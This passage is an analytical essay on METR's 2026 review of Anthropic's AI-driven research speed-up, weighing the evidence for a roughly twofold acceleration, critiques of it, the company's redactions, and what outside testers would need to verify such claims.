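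A single index is a reasonable summary for ranking current systems, but it is less reliable as evidence that a particular revision brought a broad gain. Zhu compared different systems, and release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Developers have been improving most things at once, so even separate abilities would have risen together. A system that rewrites its own code could improve just one ability.

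The engineer can check whether the gain is uneven by comparing each score with the one the index predicts. Suppose the index predicts that the new version will score 73% on both a coding test and a set of contract questions, but it scores 90% on coding and 45% on contracts. The most important fact about the gain is then its unevenness, which the index doesn't show, so she should report the two results separately.

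### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to check a company's rate of progress from inside. It examined whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that by the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold and invited METR to investigate the claim.

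METR worked on the data from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi quotes its summary of what Anthropic provided, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them;
- the computation used for different kinds of training;
- records of how efficient the training methods and hardware use had become;
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with which advances;
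- counts of code changes, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff.

METR also held about 15 interviews, which avoided especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes these two knew as much as anyone at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also made METR's work less independent of the company's view.

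AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a METR comparison that found about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Scores kept rising quickly across these models after the jump at Mythos, which makes it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. As thezvi points out, one could argue for that view if only the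 public models were counted.

METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the index's statistical interval because METR also allows for the chance that the index misrepresents progress. METR's staff disagreed, though most of those on the project settled on about two.

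*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, gives METR's reasons for thinking a clear acceleration would be surprising. Each advance tends to be harder than the last, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to double the pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now says he was seriously wrong. It is somewhat reassuring that people accepted a result that contradicted their own forecasts, though they did so on evidence most readers can't see.

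Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Nearly every version still gave a ratio of about two. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he gets a ratio of about 1.4. In the example of a rise from ten to 19 points a year, about five of the 19 points would then be due to the larger run and wouldn't recur every year.

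Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, and that they are just the evidence Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the whole case rests on one graph, but it doesn't show that Ord misread the graph. On the public evidence alone, a figure of 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9.

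### Compute, hiring or Claude

The rate of progress could have doubled for several reasons, the most obvious being computing power. Anthropic trains its models with more of it every year, but that alone can't explain why progress sped up. Suppose that training compute quadruples every year and that each quadrupling adds five points to the index. Compute then contributes five points a year both before and after October 2025. To explain the acceleration, compute would have had to start growing faster. METR had the company's training figures and is confident that no such change caused the acceleration.

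This doesn't fully answer Ord. Even if compute grows steadily on average, the company can save it up for one very large run, which will make that year look unusually good. But this explanation becomes less plausible with each later model that stays on the steeper line.

METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress is now twice as fast as before, removing AI's share of the increase would leave a pace 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), so even METR's central estimates don't imply that AI alone has doubled the pace.

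METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other explanations. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. Researchers described promising ideas they had found by giving Claude many suggestions to try, and METR saw early signs of Claude doing research on its own in several parts of the training process.

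The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to that earlier period. Ruling out alternatives also works only if the list of them is complete, and an outsider can't easily tell what is missing. The estimate may be right, but the published argument for it is much weaker than the one for the change in rate.

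Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. METR's trial with software developers had already shown that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

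The twelvefold figure and the doubled pace don't have to conflict. Suppose that making everyone k times as productive multiplies the pace of research by

$$k^{a}$$

where a is less than 1, because the researchers still share the same processors and wait for the same training runs. If a is 0.28, a twelvefold gain in productivity doubles the pace. If a is 0.5, it would make research about 3.5 times as fast. Without a good estimate of a, even an accurate poll couldn't give METR the company's speed-up.

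People may also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to consider its present situation just as good as one where its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Few people answering a quick poll are likely to have had that comparison in mind. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

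Counts of code don't rely on opinion, but they require other assumptions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, though not all of his colleagues agree. In a simple model where coding and other work contribute equally and total output is the square root of their product, eight times the code for the same effort multiplies output by about 2.8.

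Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. That is a strong assumption, since in the GitHub study releases rose far less than lines of code. A researcher could check the assumption by asking experienced programmers to compare random samples of old and new code without knowing which is which.

### Too high or too low

METR gives three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

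The last of these could matter a lot, because a low starting rate makes any later rate look more impressive. If rivals had been gaining 14 points a year and Anthropic only ten, a rise to 19 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's own past rate but only about 1.4 times its rivals'. Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he ended up convinced.

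METR also gives reasons why its figure may be too low. Some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months, and more automation of research could speed up progress again. The AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Rodriguez mentions that models' math scores haven't accelerated much, although AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

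METR found no limit on computing power, data or new methods that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. The doubling is an estimate of the recent past, so the engineer can't rely on it as a forecast.

### Growth on real research tasks

Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data raises a more basic doubt about all these measurements. He found a more than thirtyfold gap between the two, which wouldn't affect an estimate of the growth rate if it stayed constant. But he also claims that the horizon is growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. If he's right, the benchmarks overstate the rate for real work.

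We can roughly check the speed of the gain using OpenAI's published success rates for research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. If we place each group at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale and fit METR's curve, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March 2026 to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling roughly every five months.

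This is a crude estimate. The March figure is well below the shortest tasks in the data, OpenAI measured its own agents, and its researchers chose which jobs to hand over. The estimate also uses a 50% success rate, and Naam is right that someone who has to rely on the agents may care more about an 80% rate. But the result makes it harder to argue that real research tasks show almost no improvement. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads also suggests improvement, though Claude helped to rate it.

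METR's example from mathematics is a poor answer to Naam. A proof of a famous conjecture is a major achievement, but a program can often check it, so it belongs to the same favoured class of tasks as the benchmarks. Zhu's finding that scores on the economic benchmarks rise and fall with scores on the academic ones is more relevant. But a benchmark of professional work has instructions and a scoring rule, and much of the difficulty of a real job is deciding what to do without them. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and says it is less sure about broader ones.

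### What Anthropic had said before

In the months before METR's report, Anthropic made several statements about the pace of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Two system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, followed in September and October.

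| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| October | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| November | METR's report | About 1.9 |

The estimates are consistent, but they would leave readers with quite different impressions. A speed-up of 1.9 is at least 1.5 and less than 2, and METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it worked through Anthropic's private numbers for August. "Less than 2" was true of that number, but nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

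METR reviewed both the public version and a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had already written that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By November, METR was hearing that this had happened, and that most of the speed-up came from AI that assists researchers.

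The threshold can be read as a claim about rate ("twice as fast as last year") or about cause ("twice as fast as without AI"). On METR's central estimates, the first would be true and the second false, because some of the acceleration has sources other than AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads Anthropic's policy to mean that the company has already passed its threshold.

Anthropic has since changed its position. Rodriguez reports that the company says in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications. An earlier amendment had added text on AI safety a few days before METR's report, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The admission is partly against the company's interests, since crossing the line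 brings expensive security commitments. But Anthropic wants to sell shares, so it also benefits when investors believe its products are improving quickly, and the filing therefore isn't independent confirmation of METR's result.

### What an outside tester needs to see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on what was removed. The conclusions did depend on the removed material. Anthropic took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress down.

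Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR left out an alternative cause or gave one piece of evidence too much weight. This is a serious loss because another careful group could have reached a different number from the same evidence. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

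Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He writes that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He calls this a tradeoff, thinks Anthropic made the right choice, and says the company is still weighing it. He promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

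His argument is strong for a training method that a rival could copy, but weaker for totals and ratios, such as how fast training compute has grown relative to an earlier year. Those figures would help readers check METR's conclusion while giving a competitor little practical help. An outsider can't tell how many of the removed passages are of each kind. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing weakness in the evidence could also use the same defence, so it can't reassure anyone who doesn't already trust Anthropic or METR.

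Checking a claim about the rate of improvement requires the less intrusive kind of access. The tester should get a score and a date for every model the company has trained, including the ones it abandoned, because leaving out failures can create a false trend. The date should be when training ended, rather than the release date. Suppose a company improves its models at a constant pace but cuts the delay before release from six months to one over the course of a year. That year's releases will contain 17 months of progress, and the pace will seem to have risen by about 40%.

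She should also be able to run a sample of old and new models on her own held-out tasks, using the same harness for all of them, since the company wrote most of the benchmarks in its index. None of this requires her to understand how the models work. For METR's review of the February risk report, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. That helped METR judge the company's argument, but a tester still needs dated scores and models to run.

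Verifying a claim about what caused a gain requires the company's records of compute, staff, data and methods, and preferably an experiment. Anthropic could randomly assign research tasks to be done by people using either the latest model or one from a year ago. If the times for similar tasks typically differ by a factor of 2.2, about 11 tasks in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of speed, and about 75 to detect a speed-up of 1.3 times. The published list of what METR received includes no such experiment. The experiment would slow some of Anthropic's work for some weeks and would measure the speed of individual tasks rather than that of the whole company, but it would separate Claude's contribution from everything else that changed that year.

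Some of the evidence will probably have to stay secret. Anthropic could then let a second group see the unredacted data under the same terms and estimate AI's share without knowing METR's answer. If the estimates were 80% and 30%, the public would learn that AI's share is still very uncertain, without rivals learning how to train a better model.
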